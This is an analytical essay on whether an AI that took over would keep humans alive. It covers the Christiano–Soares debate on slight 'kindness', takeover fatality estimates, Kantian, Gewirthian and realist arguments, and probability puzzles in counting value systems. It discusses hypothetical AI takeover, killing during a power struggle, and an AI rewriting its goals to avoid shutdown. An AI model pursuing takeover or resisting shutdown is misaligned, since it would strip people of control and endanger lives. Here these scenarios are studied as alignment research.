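An AI could want humans around without caring how they fare, like the student who wants readers for *Ulysses*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and finds humans very symmetrical. It would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person and using few resources to store the copies, much as egg farmers keep hens. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from factory farms. It argues that farm animals suffer because farmers want something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to keep them in bad conditions. The two arguments are compatible because the symmetry-loving AI does have a use for humans.

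Christiano thinks Soares makes the target seem much narrower than it is. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, they normally try something else. Christiano imagines a weak species wondering whether arriving humans will murder them. One of them says the humans would gain nothing by it and seem to care a little, so they may leave everyone alone. Another says the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano finds the second fear far-fetched, because helpers who respect autonomy don't need a theory of what others would want on ideal reflection to see that they don't want to be killed.

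Soares answered that he had in mind a slower failure, in which creatures without consistent preferences might agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant pointed out that a helper worried about this could leave the creatures alone.

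Soares's cases are stronger evidence that people would live badly than that they would die. In most of the examples in the supplement, people still exist in some form. If minimal concern only has to include a wish that people not be killed, many versions of pseudokindness would qualify. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a random unfriendly AI would keep humans and warp them rather than kill them. He also said the argument supported a chance of at least one in 1,000. He could imagine that "grant all their wishes" was a common way for a mind's drives to turn out, but he was much more sceptical about "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way".

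Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different worry. He suspects that the concept of kindness to existing beings will stop making sense to a mind as it grows more powerful and thinks harder. Someone from an earlier age might have been shocked that people today do nothing for the gods. We do nothing for them because we stopped believing that the concept referred to anything, not because we decided to be cruel. Habryka thinks an AI could similarly stop believing that "what humans want" refers to anything. Greenblatt replied that this seemed to imply that humans, after enough reflection, would let humanity die out to free its resources for something else, which he found implausible.

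### A small preference may not get a small share

One reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents eats only peaches, rather than making apples 1 percent of their fruit.

The objection applies directly to the argument from messy preferences. Suppose an agent's utility is a sum over its goals, and each goal contributes its weight times the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The agent then does best by dividing its resources in proportion to the weights, so a goal with a trillionth of the total weight gets a trillionth of the resources. If each goal instead contributes its weight times the resources themselves, the agent does best by spending everything on the goal with the largest weight and nothing on its other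 preferences, even if it has a billion of them and some are kind.

A trillionth is also a lot in absolute terms. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, each with a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is two billion stars. That would seem like a lot to give up to spare humanity, for an agent that cares how many stars it has.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about how all matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour existing people. By slight caring, he means a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, even if that fraction amounts to many stars. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader replied that this looks like a human failure to take large numbers seriously, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely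 to share it.

I don't think either side has shown what kind of caring is typical.

Humans show the kind of concern Greenblatt describes. But the argument from messy preferences works only if that concern is also common among other minds, and having many preferences doesn't make it common.

### What both sides expect after a takeover

Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI would spend even a trillionth of its resources on humans, but they disagree less about the danger. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and that humanity should strongly avoid one. Soares doesn't claim to be highly confident that humans would get nothing, and allows that they might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Both care more about whether humanity gets to build a flourishing civilisation than about whether some humans survive,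 and an AI that gave humans a trillionth of its resources would still keep nearly all of the universe.

In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, Christiano says that complete indifference accounts for less than half of the danger he has in mind, so his 50 percent is not an estimate of how many AIs would lack kindness. An AI that cared a little might still kill people while fighting for control, fail to coordinate with other AIs to spare them, or find that sparing them took more resources than expected. Conversely, an AI with no kindness might keep people alive as part of a bargain with someone who did care.

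In 2025, Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities were. He guessed that after a takeover, AIs would have an 85 percent chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. He put the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted people dead, he expected about half of all people to die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

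Most of his optimism came from bargains. In the comments, he later separated bargains from intrinsic care and estimated about a 35 percent chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. One reader put the chance of intrinsic care at about 1 percent, arguing that if developers had managed to give an AI the right sort of care for humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

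## The case that reasoning leads to concern for others

Some philosophers think that most possible value systems contain a mistake, and that an agent that reasoned well enough would find it and come to care about others. They see values as similar to opinions about the distance to the moon. Most possible opinions about that distance are badly wrong, but any astronomer, human or alien, who measured carefully would drop them. Yudkowsky thinks values are different, because an agent that wants paperclips and gets them learns nothing that counts against wanting them. If these philosophers are right, the share of all possible value systems that include concern for others would mislead us, and we would need the share among those that a fully rational agent could keep.

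### From valuing one's own ends to valuing other people

Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. In *Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts this rule with utilitarianism, which could in principle permit sacrificing one person for the greater good.

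Korsgaard has defended an argument for Kant's rule since 1986. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, sums it up roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent pursues an end only if she takes it to be good.
2. Most of her ends are just things she happens to want, and such things have no value in themselves.
3. Something else must explain why she takes them to be good. The explanation is that she regards her own rational choice as giving them value.
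4. In regarding her choice this way, she places a value on her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

If Korsgaard is right, a miner who wants only copper digs for it because it matters to her, and so she treats what matters to her as worth pursuing. Villagers who are in her way can choose ends just as she can. She can't coherently value that ability in herself and treat their lives as an obstacle to the copper.

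Korsgaard's readers have doubted the fourth step, because something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. She now answers that valuing a person means treating that person's interests as worth serving. The miner already values herself in this way whenever she acts on an interest simply because it is hers.

This answer makes the fifth step seem harder to justify. The miner's digging shows that she values herself, but not that she values the villagers. To be consistent, she must admit that their lives matter to them as hers matters to her, but she can admit this and keep digging. A bidder at an auction likewise has no reason to stop bidding just because she knows the others want the painting as much as she does.

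Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone can't take someone from self-interest to concern for others. She argues instead that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Someone who knows a language can hardly hear it as noise, and someone who hears her name called can walk on only by ignoring the caller. When a victim asks a tormentor how he would like the same treatment, the tormentor realises that in the victim's place he would think his own tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would depend only on his being a person, and the victim is a person too, so he has to admit that he has a reason to stop.

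Ben-Moshe's *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* notes that critics have repeatedly attacked the claim that reasons are public, and uses Adam Smith's theory of moral feeling to defend a more qualified conclusion. The claim is open to attack because an agent can understand a plea without taking it as a reason. An artificial mind might understand every word of the plea and use it only to predict what the speaker would do next. If the argument depends on human feelings, it may not apply to minds that lack them.

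Even if the argument were sound, it would also show only that a reflective agent without concern for others is making a mistake, not how many agents make it. Korsgaard thinks that humans are the only animals that can reflect on the grounds of their actions, and that this makes them capable of evil as well as good.

### Rights that every agent must claim

Gewirth's argument needs only an agent who acts for purposes. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, derives a contradiction from her denial that she has rights:

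1. An agent acts for purposes that she thinks good. She needs freedom and well-being to succeed at them, so she holds that she must have both.
2. Suppose she denies that she has a right to them.
3. She then also denies that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone.
4. So she accepts that they may take these away, and that she may end up without them.
5. This contradicts what she held at the start, so she has to claim the right after all.
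6. She claims it simply because she is an agent with purposes. Other people are agents with purposes too, so she has to grant them the same right.

Well-being here includes life, health and food, protection from theft and broken promises, and education and income, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*. Agents must also help people who can't secure these things for themselves, if helping would not require a comparable sacrifice. The miner would therefore have to leave the village standing even if a fortune in copper lay under it. This comes close to concern on the refusal reading, although she might respect the villagers' rights only because she accepts the argument, without caring how they fare.

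Someone might claim rights on narrower grounds, for example because she is American. Gewirth's answer, according to a Pomona College handout (2021), is that she would have to accept that she would have no rights without her nationality, even though she would need freedom and well-being just as much. *Reason and Morality*, a critique that shares its main title with Gewirth's 1978 book, argues that he has not ruled out narrower grounds, so a rational agent could accept unequal rights.

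A more basic difficulty comes earlier, at the third and fourth steps, because someone can need something badly without claiming a right to it. A chess player must protect her king to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. The philosopher Martin Golding made a related objection, that an agent with no interest in morality would neither assert nor deny that she had rights, because she wouldn't use the concept.

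Gewirth replied that even she has to use the word "ought". If she will die unless she takes a medicine, she will agree that she ought to take it. Gewirth argued that she must then agree that she ought to be free to take it, and so that other people ought not to stop her. But this last step has the same problem as the example of the chess player's king. She can do everything she can to keep people from stopping her without thinking that they would be wrong to try.

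Gewirth insists that the agent's claim is prudential at this stage, meaning that it rests only on her own purposes. If so, she has to grant at most that other agents can make the same kind of claim for their own purposes. She can grant this and still take the copper. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) acknowledges that the move from prudential to moral rights has attracted a lot of criticism, but defends Gewirth by arguing that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general.

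Researchers have also checked the argument by computer. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes it in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and verifying proofs. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the software helped find and fix some minor problems. So the conclusion follows from the premises as the researchers encoded them. A proof checker can't establish that every agent must accept those premises, which Golding disputed.

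*Safety without alignment* (2023) concludes that if Gewirth's argument is right, his principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence. The principle could bind an agent in this sense without affecting what the agent does. People often hold contradictory views, and an agent that contradicted itself about rights could still run a mine very well. The paper on encoding the argument makes the safer claim that agents *designed* to follow the principle would be committed to respecting everyone's freedom and well-being. This claim would be true even if such agents were very rare.

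### Truths about what is worth wanting

Moral realists believe that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) describes an example that Derek Parfit used to support a view of this kind. An imaginary man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone.

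Parfit thought this showed that some final goals are irrational. If so, wanting paperclips at the expense of conscious beings might be irrational too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's claim that people can see by reasoning that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They add that natural selection is unlikely to have produced this belief, since it would have favoured concern for relatives and allies over strangers.

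The realist route to concern for others can be put in five steps:

1. There are truths about what matters that don't depend on what anyone wants.
2. One of them is that the suffering of others matters.
3. A careful enough thinker can come to know these truths.
4. An agent who knows that something matters will care about it and act accordingly.
5. So careful enough thinkers will care about others.

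David Hume would have rejected the fourth step. He thought we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason alone can't make us want anything. He wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Petersen turns this into a dilemma about agents that revise their final goals. If an agent judges its goal by some standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and doesn't reflect anything the agent has learned.

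The philosopher Sharon Street answers Parfit by working out how someone like his man would live. Her version, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to outwit her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She seems irrational because she is working against herself. Street then imagines someone with a bizarre evolutionary history who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. He can calmly book the operation and turn up for it, and it is hard to find any mistake in his thinking.

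Petersen agrees that this person is coherent, but thinks he has an ordinary goal. He wants to avoid distress, and on Tuesdays pain doesn't distress him. The same explanation won't work for Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined him in a reply to Korsgaard. Gibbard's Caligula is thoroughly coherent and wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He wants it every day, plans well and has no illusions about what his victims feel. Street calls such figures "ideally coherent eccentrics", and thinks that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts from. A realist can still say Caligula is wrong about what matters, but Caligula won't discover this by checking his beliefs, plans and wants against one another.

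If reasoning requires only coherence, reflection will rule out some value systems, such as one that prefers copper to gold, gold to silver, and silver to copper. But it won't make kindness more common relative to cruelty, because multiplying all of a kind agent's utilities by −1 gives an equally coherent hostile agent.

Bostrom, whom Petersen quotes, answers Parfit differently. He argues that even if the man in Parfit's example is not fully rational, he could still be highly intelligent, because he could be excellent at working out how to get what he wants. If Bostrom is right, concern for others could be universal among fully rational agents but rare among powerful ones.

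### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Realists need something like it for their fourth step, because otherwise an agent might know that suffering matters and not care.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers on realism and internalism. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 percent towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share who accept both could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percent. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically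 normal or practically rational.

Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls something wrong. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that would not make it any less dangerous. Motivation can also be genuine but too weak to prevent harm, as with the mildly kind miner, who cares about the villagers and still digs.

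People sometimes offer the history of science as evidence that intelligence and moral insight go together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung cites, points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard, the Nazi mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger themselves, so their leaving is weak evidence of moral insight. All of these people also had human feelings to start with, so any pattern among them may not hold for minds without such feelings.

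The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, more usefully, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. He points to evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, agents that acquire their intelligence by learning will tend to be more responsive to others than we would expect if their values were drawn at random, though he doesn't claim that every intelligent agent must be moral. Dung replies that an agent might come to understand morality through such learning without wanting to act on it. The evidence about psychopaths can't settle this, because psychopaths are human and learn in human ways.

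### Whether a superintelligence would rethink its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligence with alien goals use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving a given goal. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They accept that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal. But they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that such a machine could also question its goals.

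Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason so far beyond the game could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, all else being equal, and reject it as false. If the program's utility is the number of games it wins, then killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero when the number of wins is held fixed. Greater intelligence would make the program less likely to believe this false claim, just as it makes an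 agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

For the same reason, Häggström expects such agents to change their final goals rarely, if ever, outside special strategic situations. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be the goal it already has. Dung compares such an agent to a footballer who wants her team to win, and so has a reason not to start wanting the other side to win, since she might then join them. Humans do change their goals, but Häggström thinks this may be because they are confused about what final goals they have, if any.

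Häggström admits that part of his reply is circular, because he assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which his opponents could deny. They would be right to deny it if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

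Müller and Cannon make a good case that a general intelligence could revise its goals, but they don't show that it would come to care about people. They even think that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept that view.

Armstrong argues against the claim that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. If they did, nobody could build a superintelligence with some other goal, even if they foresaw the problem and tried everything to avoid it. Nor could anyone build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers factual questions accurately, because an agent of human intelligence with any other goal could ask the oracle which action would best achieve it, and together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. These are strong arguments that an unkind superintelligence could exist,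 but they leave open how often an agent would stay unkind if nobody were trying to keep it that way.

An agent can also acquire concern without any moral insight. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to switch it off. They would not trust a promise to look after them, because they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise later. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier for them to understand. As a result, it does not want to turn them into paperclips even when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

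Unlike Bostrom's calculator of pi, the rewritten agent won't turn against people at that point, because it now cares about them for their own sake, even though it chose to care in order to get more paperclips. But choosing to care works only if others can see at least some of its values and are strong enough to affect it. The same reasoning could lead it to adopt a desire for revenge, to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues expect that in a very competitive world, agents would end up with almost the same utility function, one suited to surviving among the others. That function might include very little kindness to anyone too weak to bargain.

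### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen thinks concern for others could emerge as an agent works out what its own goal means. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper and people have gone into making more clips. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the agent would have to learn what its final goal was.

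Hume's dilemma seems to rule this out. Petersen answers that an agent can judge possible goals by how well they fit with its plans and other beliefs. This standard of coherence can guide the agent's reasoning without being a further goal. Coherence includes cooperating with one's future self, which Hortense fails to do.

For software, however, the future self has no clear boundary. A program can copy itself, and Petersen sees no sharp line between its later self and a separate successor that pursues the same goal. He also sees none between the program and its designers, since it is continuing what they started. The program would therefore treat their intentions as evidence of what its own goal is, and realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers are linked to other people in similar ways, so the program would end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen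 thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The argument relies heavily on the absence of sharp lines, but two things can be very different without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight are. An agent could also understand perfectly why its designers made it and still not want what they wanted. Many people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants but choose to have none.

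*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. Until the machine knew these values, it would have a reason not to harm people, since the values would probably forbid it. But learning that the envelope mentioned only paperclips would make the machine more dangerous. Petersen also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent adjusts its goals to suit the facts, like someone who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. Such an agent would drift towards goals that were easy to satisfy, which seldom include other people's welfare.

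In 2016, Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He later called the comfort it offered "pretty cold". He also allows that the argument may not apply to simple goals, such as making as many clips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size, because an agent could have the complete goal from the start and have nothing left to learn about it.

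### Where goals come to rest

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. A convergence point is a goal where this movement can end. The share of values that include concern for others after reflection is then the total probability of all the starting goals that lead to a convergence point that includes such concern.

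Suppose that, before agents reflect, 1 percent of a distribution over values includes concern for others. If most goals are convergence points, as Häggström takes the orthogonality thesis to suggest, agents mostly keep their original values and the share remains about 1 percent. Street's coherent eccentrics, whether kind or cruel, would also keep theirs. If the Tall Order is true, every sufficiently intelligent agent reaches the same convergence point, and the share among them becomes either 100 percent or zero, depending on whether morality requires concern for others.

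The correct morality might require concern for others but not human survival. Häggström points out that if the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert everything, including people, into the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would give weight to the welfare of other beings and would still kill everyone. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the pleasure maximiser gets almost everything else. If Korsgaard or Gewirth is right, however, no agent that reasons without error can settle on a goal that ignores other people's humanity or rights.

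There could also be a moderate number of convergence points. For example, three points might attract 70, 25 and 5 percent of the starting probability. The share that includes concern for others after reflection would then be 70 percent if only the first point includes it, but 5 percent if only the last does. Nobody knows how to measure how much each point would attract for real agents, or whether their goals would settle at all. If goals never settled, no value system would survive reflection, and the share would be undefined.

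If Petersen's argument works, reasoning leads agents with complicated goals towards concern for others but may leave agents with simple goals unchanged. How often values would include such concern then depends on the initial probability of simple goals. A distribution that favours short descriptions would give simple goals a lot of probability.

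## The case that the question has no definite answer

The three views so far all depend on how probable different values are. Yudkowsky's argument depends on how unlikely each detail is to come out right, and Christiano's depends on how likely a single preference is to be kind. Reflection can raise or lower the share of values that include concern for others, but that share must already have a starting value. According to the fourth view, assigning these probabilities requires an arbitrary choice, and the share changes with that choice.

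On this view, questions about agents from a known source can still have definite answers. If a mining college had trained a thousand miners, we could find out how many cared about villagers. But nobody can sample all possible value systems, so the probabilities have to be assigned some other way.

### The principle of indifference

Probabilities over possible values traditionally come from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour one over another. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer, 2009) explains the principle's appeal by supposing that the probability of a claim measures how much reason we have to believe it. If we had more reason to believe one claim than another, we would have a reason to favour it, so if we have no reason to favour either, we must have equal reason to believe both. Huemer thinks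 this is close to true by definition, though it assumes that reasons come in measurable amounts.

The principle needs a list of possibilities, and some lists are bad. Suppose a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, and you have no idea how he chose it. The obvious list has 52 cards, so the probability that he has the four of clubs is 1/52. But someone could list three possibilities, that the card is a three, a four or anything else, and give each a probability of 1/3. If a four is then equally likely to be a club or not, the four of clubs has a probability of 1/6. Few people would take the second list seriously, but the problem is harder when two lists seem equally natural.

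### Chords and cubes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. It involves a circle and a triangle with three equal sides whose corners lie on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

1. Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
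2. Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A side of the triangle lies halfway between the centre and the edge, so the chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
3. Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle, and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer if the point is less than half a radius from the centre. The points that close to the centre make up a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

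The answers differ because each method spreads the probability evenly over something different. The third method, for example, produces more short chords than the second. Most of a circle's area is far from its centre, so a random point tends to be near the edge, and chords centred there are short. If we had watched someone draw a few hundred chords, we could count the long ones, but in Bertrand's problem we know only that the chord is random.

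The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is a simpler case. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has sides under 1 cm. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But these cubes also have volumes under 1 cubic centimetre, out of a maximum of 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8. If every face area up to the maximum of 4 square centimetres is equally likely, the answer is 1/4.

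Statisticians sometimes choose the distribution with the highest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one that fits what they know. This doesn't help with the cubes, because the most spread-out distribution over lengths isn't the most spread-out over volumes.

Opinions differ on how seriously such cases undermine the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the principle in general, partly because a similar argument about neural networks has a false conclusion. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues more cautiously that the principle could survive given a suitable set of rules linking different descriptions of the same events. Nobody has proved that such rules exist or that they can't.

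### Three ways of counting values

The miner's values raise the same problem as the cubes. Suppose she adds the villagers' welfare score, multiplied by some weight, to her utility from copper, and we know only that the weight is between a trillionth and 1. She will dig around the village if the weight is above 1/8, because the villagers' score of 0.8 is then worth more to her than the 0.1 she loses in copper. If every weight is equally likely, seven in eight such miners will spare the village.

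But it is just as natural to be unsure of the weight's order of magnitude, since Christiano and Soares were arguing about millionths and trillionths. If every order of magnitude between a trillionth and 1 is equally likely, only about one miner in 13 spares the village. In both cases, every miner cares about the villagers to some extent, and neither way of being unsure about the weight is obviously right.

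Counting by outcome has a similar problem. Treating the miner's three outcomes alike gave a share of two thirds on the best-outcome reading. But without changing anything about the valley, we could divide the outcome in which the villagers die according to what she does with the empty land. If she can leave it bare or build a smelter, a reservoir or a railway, there are four outcomes without villagers and still two with them, so the share falls to one third.

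We could also count descriptions, but the result would depend on the language they are written in. Suppose every goal consists of "more" or "less" followed by one of ten nouns, including "welfare". Then one goal in 20, "more welfare", is kind. If the language had "health", "safety" and "friendship" instead of "welfare", it would have 12 nouns and 24 goals, and three of them, or one in eight, would be kind. A simplicity prior also depends on the language.

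### Why infinity makes it worse

With cards and cubes, we can at least treat the possibilities on a given list equally. With infinitely many value systems, this may be impossible. Suppose the goals of having exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on all have the same probability, *p*. These probabilities must add up to 1. If *p* is zero, they add up to zero. If *p* is above zero, the total exceeds 1 once we include enough goals. For example, if *p* were one in a million, the first two million goals would have a total probability of 2. So these goals cannot all have the same probability.

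Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the same proof for a quantity that could be any positive number, by cutting the number line into pieces of length 1. The proof uses a rule called countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of an endless list of separate possibilities happens is the sum of their probabilities. Pruss doesn't think good reasoning always has to follow this rule. He imagines learning that a bomb will go off at a random place in an infinite universe. The standard theory doesn't allow equal probabilities here, but it would still be silly to worry about the Earth. A blast in the Andromeda galaxy is more than 10^44 times as likely as one within a thousand miles of us, and we can know this without knowing the size of the universe.

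This comparison works because both regions are finite. The value systems that include concern for other beings and those that don't are both infinite in number, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing Guth's odd and even numbers.

Utility functions over infinitely many outcomes pose a further problem. With three outcomes, a utility function is a point in three-dimensional space, and we can compare regions of that space by volume. With infinitely many outcomes, the space has infinitely many dimensions, and nothing in it behaves like ordinary volume. A ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one along each axis. Equal balls should have equal volumes, so if the small balls have any volume, the large one has an infinite amount. Similar reasoning shows that every ball has either infinite volume or none, so we can't use volume to measure what fraction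 of the space a group of value systems takes up.

We can still define probabilities on such a space. For instance, we could draw each outcome's utility separately, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. But this is only one option, and a strange one. An agent with values drawn this way might love a world with a million paperclips and hate the same world with one more. Gallow assumes that an agent's liking for some outcomes gives no information about its liking for others. This assumption has met the same objection, that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly.

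### The same objection to fine-tuning

Philosophers of religion have debated these obstacles for decades in connection with the fine-tuning argument. Physicists have found that life would be impossible if certain constants, such as the relative strengths of the basic forces, were a little different. Defenders of the argument conclude that the constants are very unlikely to suit life by chance, and many take this as evidence of a designer. Their reasoning resembles the claim that concern for others occupies only a small part of a vast space of possible values.

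McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, object that the narrow ranges don't yield a small probability, because they don't yield a probability at all. Pruss illustrates this with a constant that could have been any positive number but had to be between 8.0 and 20.2 for life to exist. If it couldn't have exceeded a million, the probability of that range would be about 0.0000122. Without a limit, no even distribution exists. We could work out the probability for higher and higher limits, and it would approach zero. But it would also approach zero if life were possible for every value from a ten-billionth to ten billion, and nobody would call that fine-tuned. (Pruss accepts the consequence and defends the argument for the wide range too.)

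One could restrict the constant to a finite range. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, reply that one can get almost any probability by choosing a suitable range, so the choice of range would itself need fine-tuning. The philosopher John Leslie had suggested considering only the local area. If a bullet hits a fly with no other flies near it, we suspect a marksman, even if there are swarms of flies further away. Colyvan and colleagues answer that one must still specify, without begging the question, how far the local area extends.

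The objection also applies to arguments that rely only on how small a set of value systems is. If we try to give equal weight to infinitely many value systems, any finite set of them gets a share of zero. A finite set of ruthless value systems also gets zero, so a share of zero can't show that kindness is rarer than ruthlessness.

Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, thinks the fine-tuning argument survives. Physical theory may limit the values a constant can take, and people can judge a coincidence very unlikely without treating all those values as equally probable. Some mathematicians also allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* adds that the same difficulty arises in testing any theory with adjustable constants. These replies are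 better at defending fine-tuning than at establishing what share of possible values includes concern for others. Infinitesimals would let each paperclip goal have some probability, but they wouldn't determine which goals to group together or what to treat as equally probable.

A related dispute is about what the designer would want. The fine-tuning argument needs a designer who is reasonably likely to want life, and sceptics say that nobody can know the tastes of a mind so unlike ours. In *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, Donahue illustrates their case with a designer that might prefer a universe with a single iron atom, or with fourteen argon atoms scattered across billions of light years. Defenders reply that this scepticism goes too far, because if the stars rearranged themselves to spell the Nicene Creed in English, we would surely conclude that a mind had intended it, however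 alien that mind was.

Donahue agrees that a mind's strangeness doesn't make every guess about it worthless. But he points out that the probability could still be tiny, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has to give a positive reason. His own reason is that life has objective value. To apply this reason to possible agents in general, he would need something like the moral realist's claim that a mind which recognises what matters will also care about it.

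### When two value systems are the same

Values may have natural limits, because real minds are finite. A trillion bits can specify only a finite number of minds, so each of those minds can be given the same probability. But several minds can have the same values, so giving each mind the same probability is different from giving each value system the same probability.

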